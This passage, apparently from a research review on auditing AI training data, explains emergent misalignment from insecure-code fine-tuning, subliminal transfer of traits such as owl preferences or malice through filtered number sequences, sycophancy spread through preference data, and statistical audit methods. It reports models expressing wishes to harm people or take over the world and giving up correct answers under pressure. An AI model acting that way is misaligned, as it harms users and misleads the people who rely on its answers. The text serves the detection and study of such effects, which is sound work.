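Goel and colleagues used measurements inside a model to identify the tenth of the empathetic conversations that did most to weaken privacy. Removing them cut GPT-4o mini's loss from 24.3 to 14.9 per cent. The worst conversations tended to be long, personal accounts of a user's feelings with a warm response, which is what a developer would want from a dataset of this kind. In the office data, GPT-4o mini still lost 65 per cent even when the data was balanced so that half the responses came from the assistant that asked permission.

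### Insecure code, where each row is at fault

Emergent misalignment is a related effect, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues reported it earlier in 2025, after fine-tuning models to write code with security flaws that the responses didn't mention. The models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts the rate at 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

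When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the flaws alone did not cause it. It also mattered that the assistant had slipped the flaws into code for someone who hadn't asked for them, but that too is visible in each prompt and response.

False statements raise the same issue in a milder form. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model on false facts can make it misaligned. A wrong sports result looks harmless, but a reader can check it against a reference book, whereas an outdated bird name or a warm reply to a sad story would pass most reviews.

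### Selecting a character

Two accounts of these effects have attracted the most attention. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker during pretraining, because it has to predict speeches, novels and forum posts. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training row, they ask what sort of character would give that response to that prompt, and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character.

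An idealised version uses Bayes' rule. If c is a possible character and D is a training set of prompts xᵢ and responses yᵢ, then

P(c | D) ∝ P(c) ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, c).

Weak evidence accumulates quickly because the likelihood ratios of independent rows multiply. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is a nineteenth-century speaker start at 1 to 10,000, and each outdated bird name is three times as likely to come from such a speaker as from a modern one. After nine independent rows, each with an outdated name, the odds are about 2 to 1 in favour.

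The same reasoning explains the security course case. A helpful assistant would supply flawed code when asked for it, so doing so is weaker evidence of malice than supplying it secretly.

Some of the best evidence for this account comes from studies of models' internals. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of persona-linked directions in a model's activations before any fine-tuning on bad behaviour. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of answers. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from something already in the model.

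Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the account doesn't predict whether the resulting character will be coherent, and the model that called its user Hitler clearly didn't have a coherent character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that harmful fine-tuning also makes a model worse at portraying different characters, so its role-play becomes cruder.

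On this account, a model in such cases may be portraying a character badly. Marks and colleagues suggest that Claude Haiku 4.5 habitually denies correct sums because it is combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one that says no to simple arithmetic questions and one that is knowledgeable. They may be right, but the account is hard to refute if any odd behaviour can be attributed to poor acting.

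### Ordinary learning from particular data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread of bad behaviour depends predictably on the training data. They ran a model on the training prompts before fine-tuning and averaged its activations to find the centre of the dataset. They then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that centre. After fine-tuning, responses tended to be more harmful on prompts closer to the centre. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

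The −0.73 figure is for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer of the model gave the best result. Distance would predict the harmfulness of a single response less well. It also failed to predict the effect of small changes to a prompt, such as adding a few random tokens at the end, though these sometimes changed harmfulness a great deal.

Format also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that prompts and responses based on certain human-written documents induced misalignment, but the documents alone did not do so reliably. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a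 misaligned model almost at once.

Li and colleagues take their results as evidence against a general evil persona. They reason that if fine-tuning simply switched the model to an evil character, the model should behave like one instructed to be evil, whose harmfulness should not depend on the distance from any dataset. The average correlation for instructed models was close to zero, at −0.08. But that average combines −0.66 for one model with +0.69 for another, so it is weak evidence that their harmfulness doesn't depend on distance.

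Their stronger argument is that if a single persona were responsible, removing its direction from the activations should reduce misalignment whatever the training data. But when they took the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that one set of directions carries the effect across several domains, unless the two methods identify different things.

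### What each account would flag

Under persona selection, an auditor should ask who would plausibly have written all of the responses in a dataset, and worry if the answer isn't the intended assistant. The topic of the data matters little, because the character will show up everywhere. Under the rival account, the auditor should ask which real prompts resemble the training data in content and format, and expect problems on those prompts.

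An auditor can use distance to predict where a trait is likely to appear, but not which trait it will be. Li and colleagues already knew to look for harmfulness. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) has a similar limit. It found a regular relationship, across five models, between how often a trait appears inside the training domain and how often it appears outside. To use that relationship, an auditor has to know the trait and have an already trained model to measure.

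For the bird names, only the persona question, "Who would use these names?", points towards the right answer, because it suggests someone from the nineteenth century. The distance between a request for a bird and a question about the number of states doesn't indicate that the answer will be 38. Nobody has published the distance measure for this dataset, and outsiders can't calculate it for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI doesn't release the model's activations.

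The persona account explains the two small models' results less well. A modern name given to another user is no evidence that Michael is talking to someone from the nineteenth century, so on that account adding such rows shouldn't have raised the rate from under 10 to over 70 per cent. Clarke and colleagues offer an ordinary statistical explanation. When every row pairs the bird-naming task with the name Michael, a model can learn to associate the old-fashioned style with either, and the association with the task is easier to learn. The style therefore rarely appears when Michael asks general questions, which don't involve naming birds. In the added rows, the same task gets modern names, so only the name Michael still predicts the style.

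That favours the view that ordinary learning from the data is at work. It doesn't support using distance to measure that learning, because the added requests were almost the same as the originals and should hardly have moved the centre of the dataset. The most natural reading is that pretraining supplied the nineteenth-century persona and the make-up of the whole training set determined when it appeared.

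The effect of the debugging code in the privacy experiments is harder to explain with either account. Nearly every programmer prints the value of a variable now and then, so asking who would write such code gives no reason to expect a problem. The prompts are also about software, which is presumably far removed from deciding whether to pass on a friend's medical news. Goel and colleagues suspect that the models learned to treat any available information as fit to repeat, but they proposed this after seeing the result. Ye and colleagues note that researchers had only dozens of known cases on which to test such theories, and Ye's team produced thousands more partly for that reason.

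## Faint signals that add up over thousands of examples

Each row in a dataset with a faint signal has a bias too small for a reader to notice, but these biases add up during training and change the model's behaviour.

Suppose an auditor could measure how far each row leans towards owls, on a scale where the rows of a fair set average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In a tilted set, they average 0.02. Even an ideal judge, given one row, could say which set it came from only 50.4 per cent of the time. But over n independent rows, the total lean grows in proportion to n, while the random variation in the total grows only with √n. The average therefore lies

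0.02n / √n = 0.02√n

standard errors from zero. That is 2 standard errors for 10,000 rows and 6.3 for 100,000. The rows do have to be independent. If the 100,000 rows were 10,000 different ones repeated ten times each, the figure would still be 2.

The auditor also has to know what to measure. If they checked 10,000 features of a fair set, about 455 would be more than 2 standard errors from their expected values by chance. An owl tilt of that size would not stand out, but one of 6.3 standard errors would. Training doesn't involve this search because it doesn't require singling out the feature.

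### Number sequences from a model that loves owls

Subliminal learning is the best-known effect of this kind. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which has since appeared in *Nature*. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. Give a model, the teacher, a system prompt saying that it loves owls.
2. Have the teacher continue thousands of number sequences, such as "145, 267, 389".
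3. Drop every response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune the student, which is the original model without the prompt, on the remaining sequences.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Traits also passed through code and written mathematical reasoning. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that when the teacher gave malicious answers, its students gave more of them too, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

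Several controls make it unlikely that the students learned the trait from a message hidden in the numbers. LLM judges could not identify the trait from the numbers, and neither could models with hundreds or thousands of the sequences in their prompts. Shuffling the numbers within each response eliminated the effect. The effect also depended on the teacher and student having the same or very similar base models.

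Gisler and colleagues looked for the effect in ordinary sentences. They had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and an LLM judge discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The gap was 11 points for eagles, but only 2 or 3 for wolves and elephants, and there was no reliable effect for owls. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, for example by calling them vicious bullies, its students still chose dolphins 18 points more often.

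### The log-linear account

Aden-Ali and colleagues offer a general explanation. Take a row with prompt x and response y, and an instruction s that describes the trait, such as "You really love owls". The row's score is

log p(y | s, x) − log p(y | x).

A positive score means that the instruction makes the response more likely. If the teacher writes the responses while following s, their average score for a given prompt is

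KL(p(· | s, x) ‖ p(· | x)),

which is positive whenever the instruction changes the teacher's output at all. The teacher's data therefore leans towards the instruction even when the subject is numbers. Suppose the scores average 0.0008 with a standard deviation of 0.04, which is the same tilt as in the earlier calculation. About 49 per cent of rows would score below zero, but 10,000 of them would total about 8, give or take 4.

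This doesn't yet explain why numbers should affect answers about animals. That part of the account depends on a regularity in models' log-probabilities. Imagine a table with a row for every possible instruction, a column for every possible pair of prompt and response, and a log-probability in each cell. The lecture slides by Shetty, in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, describe evidence that about 10,000 hidden features can reproduce most of this enormous table. In symbols,

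log p(y | s, x) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(x, y)⟩.

Here ψ(x, y) lists how much of each feature the prompt and response have, φ(s) lists the weight that the instruction gives to each feature, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With ∅ for no instruction, a row's score is approximately

⟨φ(s) − φ(∅), ψ(x, y)⟩.

The "owl direction", φ(s) − φ(∅), is the change in weights that the instruction causes. Shetty hypothesises that fine-tuning leaves ψ almost unchanged and mainly moves φ(∅), the model's default weights. SFT increases the sum of the rows' log-probabilities, so it pushes the default weights towards the sum of the rows' features. Differences between rows mostly cancel out in that sum, but a small lean towards owls that recurs across rows adds up and moves the default weights in the owl direction. Since those weights also apply to questions about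 animals, the student answers them somewhat as if it had the teacher's instruction.

If this is right, small positive scores in ordinary data could also add up. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on public preference data, scoring each pair by subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. Models trained on a set of high-scoring pairs learned the corresponding behaviour. In one test, models began to answer in another language although all the training examples were in English. The team also proved that, under idealised conditions, a student's changes in preference correlate with those the instruction would cause. The theorem doesn't predict how strong the trait will be, because correlated changes can still differ greatly.

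To check a dataset for a suspected trait, an auditor can write an instruction for that trait and compare the dataset's average score with that of a trusted dataset of the same type. The trusted dataset serves as the baseline instead of zero because responses from a model without the instruction score slightly below zero on average. This check covers only traits that someone thinks to test for.

### The steering-vector account

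Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the same kind of change inside the model. A steering vector is a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in a particular way when added to the model's activations. The researchers calculated a teacher vector, which is the average change the trait prompt makes to the activations, and a student vector, which is the average change fine-tuning makes.

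The student vector became closely aligned with the teacher vector during training. In students of a neutral teacher, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction. Adding the student vector to the original model made it express the trait much more often, and undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of the trait. When the teacher vector was removed from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, with its prompt still in place, almost none of the trait passed to the student.

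On this account, an owl vector makes a model talk about owls and also slightly changes which numbers it writes, in an arbitrary way specific to that model. Filtering removes the talk of owls, but the student can still learn the vector from the numbers and come to favour owls too. The vector would not have the same effect on numbers in a different base model, so there would be nothing useful to learn. The vector's effect on the model also seems to indicate which traits will transfer. For 4 of the 16 animals tested on one model, adding the teacher vector never made the model name the animal as its favourite, and none of those preferences passed to a student.

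The learned change can extend beyond text. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used students trained on number sequences to interpret prompts for an image generator. The generator drew the teacher's favourite animal more often, but the teacher's preferred colours and styles did not carry over. A constant component of the student's change, equivalent to adding a steering vector, accounted for much of the shift in how the student represented images.

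The log-linear and steering-vector accounts are largely compatible. In both, fine-tuning moves the student in the direction in which the prompt moved the teacher. The log-linear account measures that movement in output probabilities, and the steering-vector account measures it in activations. They differ mainly on whether a single vector is enough to explain the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that a single vector was enough when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector. When the preference came from a prompt, the students acquired it but showed no such vector, and training only a vector on the same numbers failed to transfer the trait.

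Part of this conflict may come from differences in measurement. Hadley and Gultepe compared their students with a vector for the animal as a topic, taken from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank, Bhatia and colleagues used the change caused by the trait prompt. This difference doesn't explain why training a vector directly failed. The teams also used different models, and Blank, Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their vector doesn't account for the whole effect.

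### How fragile the effect is

Most of these experiments used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on the rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Transfer peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. Lawrence Feng argues in a 2026 post that subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data.

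The student also needed a familiar system prompt to show the trait strongly. In one experiment, Nief and colleagues used the student's default system prompt while training it on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The student then named wolves 50 per cent of the time with that prompt but only 13 per cent without one, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. An auditor who tests a trained model under a single system prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

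Results for the same model can differ widely between teams. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students named the target animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe trained on 30,000 sequences instead of 10,000, which may partly explain the difference.

### Why it takes so many rows

A small dataset might fail to transmit a trait because it contains too little information or because the information is too noisy. To distinguish between these explanations, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, trained only a steering vector in the student, which they could compare directly with the teacher's.

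Some students learned from the numbers the teacher had written, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and others from the teacher's full probabilities for every possible next token. Students given the full probabilities recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences, while those given only the written numbers fell well short even after tens of thousands. In this setting, a small dataset is enough to identify the trait if it includes the full probabilities. Students trained on written numbers need more rows because each number is only one random draw from those probabilities.

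Near the start of training, the student's vector moves in the direction

FΔ − noise,

where Δ is the teacher's vector and F is a matrix that measures how strongly a change in each direction affects the predicted numbers. F can stretch some parts of Δ more than others, but it can't reverse them: Δ·FΔ is never negative. Apart from the noise, imitating the teacher therefore never moves the student away from it at first, whatever the data is about. The argument requires both to start from the same model, since otherwise Δ would not be a change that the student could copy.

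Further training corrects for the stretching, but magnifies the noise. In a direction where F has strength λ, the variance of the error eventually approaches

1/(Nλ),

where N is the number of training tokens. A part of the trait that affects the numbers a tenth as strongly by this measure therefore needs ten times as much data to learn equally well. With 500 sequences, students were closest to the teacher after 100 training steps and then got worse. With 8,000, they kept improving for 880 steps. Sampling new responses to the same 500 prompts worked as well as adding prompts, so an auditor who counts distinct prompts may underestimate how much a dataset can transmit.

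### A faint signal in a real training set

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model abandoned a correct answer when the user challenged it. The rate rose from 12 per cent after SFT to 32 per cent after DPO, although nobody had set out to hide anything in the preference data.

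The preference data contained almost nothing that resembled this behaviour. Only 4 per cent of the examples had more than one turn, and users corrected a fact in just 11 examples. Responses that agreed with the user's view were about as common among the rejected responses (6.4 per cent) as among the chosen ones (5.9 per cent), so the explanation that raters reward agreement doesn't fit this case.

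The source of the responses mattered more. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35 per cent of the time, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced that to 0.6 per cent. Across 15 models trained on responses from different pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the trained models' rates.

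The signal was also spread thinly across the pairs. The full effect required at least 75,000 pairs, and removing the 60,000 that one attribution method ranked as most responsible did not reduce it. The score from the log-linear account was little better at identifying the responsible pairs. Students trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs were at most 3 points more sycophantic than students trained on random pairs.

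This may not be subliminal learning in the original sense, because the student and the two writers came from different model families. The large model is also better at most tasks, and the student may have learned some general quality of its responses that makes the student give way under pressure. Either way, auditors have reason to test the models that wrote the data, since their behaviour may predict the student's better than the text does.

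### Whether the signals mean anything to a reader

A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If subliminal learning works through associations like this, a sufficiently expert reader could in principle find the trait in the data. But if it works through accidents in a model's parameters, the data contains nothing that a reader could understand without the model.

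Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the original filtering missed meaningful references to the traits. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that generated the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones are associated with a trait. That is weaker evidence against her suspicion than it sounds, because if the tilt is small enough, even an ideal judge would do hardly better than chance on a single row, even if the tilt had a sensible explanation.

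The shuffling result is more persuasive, because a surplus of nines would survive shuffling but the effect did not. The need for a shared base model points the same way, since unrelated models learn many of the same associations from human writing. Hadley and Gultepe ran a more direct test by adding random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student, reasoning that noise should obscure meaningful associations but add to accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. However, noise could also strengthen transfer by making the model's output more sensitive to its prompt, and they tried only one form of noise.

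The argument that meaning carries the signal is stronger for ordinary text. Gisler and colleagues can't rule out slight differences in meaning between their teachers' paraphrases, which no people checked. Some traits have transferred even after the data was filtered, including between different base models. A commenter on *subliminal learning across models*, an Alignment Forum post, would call such cases "subtle generalization" and considers them more predictable. The high-scoring preference pairs also affected unrelated models, which suggests that the pairs carried something those models had in common.

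Someone with the right model can identify the trait from data that looks meaningless to a reader. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system prompt that made the number sequences most probable. They first fitted an artificial prompt made of arbitrary numerical values, then had the same model put it into words and kept the wording that best fitted the data. The resulting prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. They also tried having GPT-5.4-mini propose prompts, based on examples from the data and how well its earlier attempts had fitted, but it never named the animal.

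Unlike the log-linear score, this method doesn't require anyone to guess the trait. It even worked on datasets that had failed to change the student, so data can contain a signal that a trial training run doesn't reveal. Hu and colleagues tested it mainly on data built to contain a signal, though on random preference pairs it almost always returned a generic prompt. A simpler measurement, average activations, showed no trace of the animal in Hadley and Gultepe's tests, although Li, Dai and colleagues used it to predict where harmful behaviour would spread.

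To settle the dispute, an expert would have to name the trait without access to the teacher. Telling owl numbers from ordinary ones would not be enough, because the two must differ somehow for training to have any effect. A fair test would provide tens of thousands of sequences for each of many traits, allow any statistical tools, and include traits for which the expert had seen no labelled examples. Researchers could also give the same preference to unrelated base models and compare how their numbers change. Similar changes would suggest that the models had all learned the same association from human writing. Existing evidence makes that unlikely for number sequences, but the question is still open for ordinary prose.

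## Counting, statistical tests and clustering

Counting, statistical tests and clustering can find many skewed proportions, repeated structures and correlations in a dataset, usually with little time or compute. But an auditor who has only the dataset's text can't recover a preference for owls from number sequences.

### Why spot checks fail

The simplest audit is to read some rows. If k of a dataset's N rows matter and someone reads n rows at random, the chance of seeing at least one that matters is about

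1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ.

In Tülu 3's SFT data, 220 of 940,000 prompts teach the model who made it. A reader of 200 random rows has a 4.6 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them, and would need to read about 12,800 rows for a 95 per cent chance. Even then, the reader might see only one such row, with a sensible answer that suggests no problem. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least three, the reader would need to read about 26,900 rows.

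A program can search every row, which removes the sampling problem, but someone still has to decide what to search for.

### How a correlation audit works

A correlation audit checks many features at once:

1. List features of the prompts, such as words, punctuation, length and language, and behaviours in the responses, such as refusing or writing code.
2. For each pair of feature and behaviour, count the rows that have both, only one or neither. Keep separate counts for each chunk.
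3. Measure the strength of each association.
4. Test whether chance could explain it.
5. Adjust for the number of tests.
6. Find out which chunks the rows come from, and read some of them.

There are two common measures of strength. Lift is how many times more common the behaviour is in rows with the feature than in the whole dataset:

lift = P(behaviour | feature) / P(behaviour).

The log-odds ratio compares rows with and without the feature. If the behaviour's rate is p₁ with the feature and p₀ without it, the ratio is

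ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)].

The table shows three features in an invented dataset of 100,000 rows, 5,000 of them refusals. In the last column, z is the difference between p₁ and p₀ divided by its standard error.

| Prompt contains | Rows | Refusals | Refusal rate | Lift | Log-odds ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "detonate" | 4 | 2 | 50% | 10 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| "kindly" | 2,000 | 300 | 15% | 3.0 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
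| a question mark | 60,000 | 3,600 | 6% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 17.8 |

"Detonate" has the highest lift, but only four rows contain it. The question mark has a lift of just 1.2, yet the evidence for its association with refusals is almost as strong as for "kindly". An auditor needs both lift and z, because in a large dataset even a trivial difference can have a high z.

Lift can also understate an association when the behaviour or source is common. One coding chunk supplies about 11 per cent of Tülu 3's prompts and 85 per cent of the occurrences of "elucidate", a lift of 7.4. The lift could not exceed 8.8 even if every occurrence came from that chunk. The odds of finding the word in a prompt, however, are about 45 times as high inside the chunk as outside it.

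Murray and colleagues used 25,000 attribute clusters. Testing each one at the 5 per cent level would produce about 1,250 false alarms if none was connected with the behaviour. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which here raises the required z from 1.96 to about 4.75. "Kindly" and the question mark pass easily, while "detonate" fails. The problem is far worse for pairs of features, because 25,000 features make about 312 million pairs.

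Repeated rows inflate z without adding evidence, so it makes sense to remove duplicates first.

The counts by chunk show whether an association appears only when chunks are combined, as in the earlier example of formal wording and code. Suppose 1,400 of the 2,000 "kindly" prompts come from a safety chunk where 20 per cent of prompts are refused, and the other 600 come from chunks where 3.3 per cent are refused. If the refusal rate within each chunk is the same with or without the word, there are no bad refusals to look for, but adding "kindly" to harmless prompts in the other chunks would weaken the link between the word and refusal.

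Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, automated much of this process. They used an SAE to label each text with tens of thousands of features, then scored each pair of features i and j by normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = ln[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))] / (−ln P(i, j)).

The numerator is the logarithm of lift. The score runs from −1 for features that never occur together to 1 for features that always do. Many high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so the team kept only pairs whose descriptions had dissimilar meanings.

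In a sample of 10,000 rows from Tülu 3's data, the method linked mathematics, lists and LaTeX in prompts with "hope" in responses. The team read the rows and found the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new prompts with different combinations of features and found that problems with several parts and a character triggered the phrase, sometimes even when the problem was about coding.

### Whether a single feature should predict the answer

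A correlation audit produces a list of associations but doesn't show which ones are flaws. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strict position that no single feature should carry any information about the answer in a language-understanding task. If there are two possible answers, each should be correct in half of the examples containing any given word. The word "amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. A model that relies on the word has learned how reviewers tend to write, and may not understand the sentence.

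They also show how a mild human bias produces such correlations. Suppose people creating a dataset reject an example with probability r whenever a certain word appears with the less expected label, and replace it with a new one. Among the examples they keep with that word, the expected label's share is

1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6 per cent instead of 50. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce the bias, but does make it easier to detect. The bias reaches a z of 4.75 after the word has occurred about 8,100 times.

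Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. A very large number of words, including "for", "to" and "near", were significantly associated with one of the answers. Earlier studies had ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which measures only the strength of an association and so overlooks common words with a slight skew.

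Models had learned these slight skews too. When the team gave a trained model only a single word, words with a high z raised the probability of the associated answer by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with a low z. On a second inference dataset, the difference was only 2 points.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that some features predict the answer for good reasons. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict a favourable review. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the opinion the same, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" is the worrying one, because it would fail among people who dislike pizza.

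Removing every correlation would also require very strange text. In Eisenstein's toy grammar, half of all favourable reviews would have to use a negated criticism, such as "wasn't disappointing". The word "delicious" would then not predict sentiment by itself, but adding or removing it could still reverse a sentence's meaning, so a feature can matter without showing any correlation.

Part of this disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful clue for someone who only wants to classify reviews accurately. For an assistant's training data, Eisenstein's substitution test is more practical. Changing only "explain" to "elucidate" in a prompt shouldn't switch the response to code, but changing "in English" to "in Python" should.

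### Predicting the answer from part of the example

Testing features one at a time can miss cues that consist of several features together. A partial-input test lets a model look for combinations. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe four steps:

1. Choose which part of each example to keep.
2. Remove the rest from the training and test sets.
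3. Train a new model on the reduced training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test set.

If the missing part should be essential but the model still does well, the remaining part contains clues to the answer.

The best-known use of this test is on SNLI. Its makers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It chose the right label 67 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for always choosing the most common label.

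The workers had taken shortcuts, often making a sentence false by adding a word such as "nobody" or "no". To write a sentence that might be true, they added a purpose or another detail, which made it longer. True sentences tended to be short and general, with words such as "animal" and "outdoors". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example turned dogs in a field into "animals outdoors" and had puppies running "to catch a stick".

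These patterns, known as annotation artefacts, had made models look better than they were. One leading model scored 93 per cent on the examples that the classifier had labelled correctly without the caption, but 73 per cent on the rest. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the same test to ten datasets and recommended that reports on new datasets include it. Some still do, such as *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian culture.

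Deleting the easy examples can create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in examples with the other two labels, so it would become a clue to those labels. They suggest balancing such features across the labels instead.

A low score on a partial-input test doesn't prove that a dataset is sound. Feng and colleagues added a code word to each premise and each hypothesis, chosen so that the two words together revealed the label but neither did alone. Partial-input models could do no better than chance, while a model that saw both sentences could get every answer right without understanding them. Something similar happens in the real SNLI data, where giving a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy from 70.1 to 74.6 per cent, although a person would find the noun almost useless.

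A high score on a multiple-choice test without the questions isn't always a sign that the test is flawed. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer choices from multiple-choice tests. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 56 per cent on a school science test. The models' written reasoning showed some superficial tricks, such as picking the "messiest" number, but the models often inferred the missing question. On the science test, their guess matched the real question 83 per cent of the time when their answer was right, compared with 9 per cent when it was wrong. A simple classifier is therefore often better for auditing, because it can pick up crude cues but can't reconstruct a missing question.

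The same approach can work for post-training data. An auditor could give a classifier only the length, punctuation and first three words of each prompt and have it predict whether the response is a refusal. For preference data, the auditor could hide the prompt and have the classifier predict the winner from the two responses. Some success would be harmless, since an incoherent response should lose whatever the prompt was.

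### Telling two datasets apart

A classifier can also learn to identify which dataset a row came from. If it does better than chance on new rows, the datasets differ in some way, even if nobody has thought to look for the difference.

Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced this test for image collections in 2011. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated it with three large modern collections meant to be diverse, and a neural network identified the source of 84.7 per cent of images. Researchers have since applied the test to brain scans and pictures of licence plates, according to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026).

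Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, did the same for text. They used C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, three pretraining datasets filtered from the same web archive in similar ways. A small language model identified the source of 74.8 per cent of passages, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. On C4 and FineWeb alone, it scored 88 per cent, while two machine-learning researchers who had studied examples averaged 63 per cent.

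The team altered the texts and retrained the classifier to find out which features it was using. Its accuracy on C4 and FineWeb was 87.4 per cent with the original text and 72.4 per cent without formatting such as line breaks and list markers. Word frequencies alone gave 63.5 per cent. When another model rewrote the texts with little formatting, accuracy was still 66 per cent. Formatting, vocabulary and subject matter all contributed to the classifier's accuracy.

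Models trained on such datasets reproduce the differences. The team trained a classifier to tell three datasets apart, then applied it to text generated by three language models, each pretrained on one of those datasets. It identified the right dataset 89.2 per cent of the time, compared with 89.8 per cent for the original texts.

An auditor could use this method to compare a new chunk with trusted data of the same kind, then read the rows that the classifier labels with the most confidence. Mansour and Heckel acknowledge that it works less well when two datasets have the same sources in different proportions. Suppose two datasets differ only in that a phrase occurs in 5 per cent of the rows in one and 1 per cent of the rows in the other. Even the best possible classifier would be right only 52 per cent of the time. On 16,384 test rows, that is still five standard errors above chance, so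 an auditor should compare a low score with its margin of error before dismissing it.

### Finding near-duplicates

Exact matching finds identical rows but misses copies with small edits. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that exact matching identified 5.8 per cent of 13,197 WildChat user prompts as duplicates, while the MinHash method identified 31.3 per cent.

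MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts, which is the number of short pieces they share divided by the number of different pieces in the two combined. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) gives a typical procedure:

1. Break each text into overlapping pieces of five characters.
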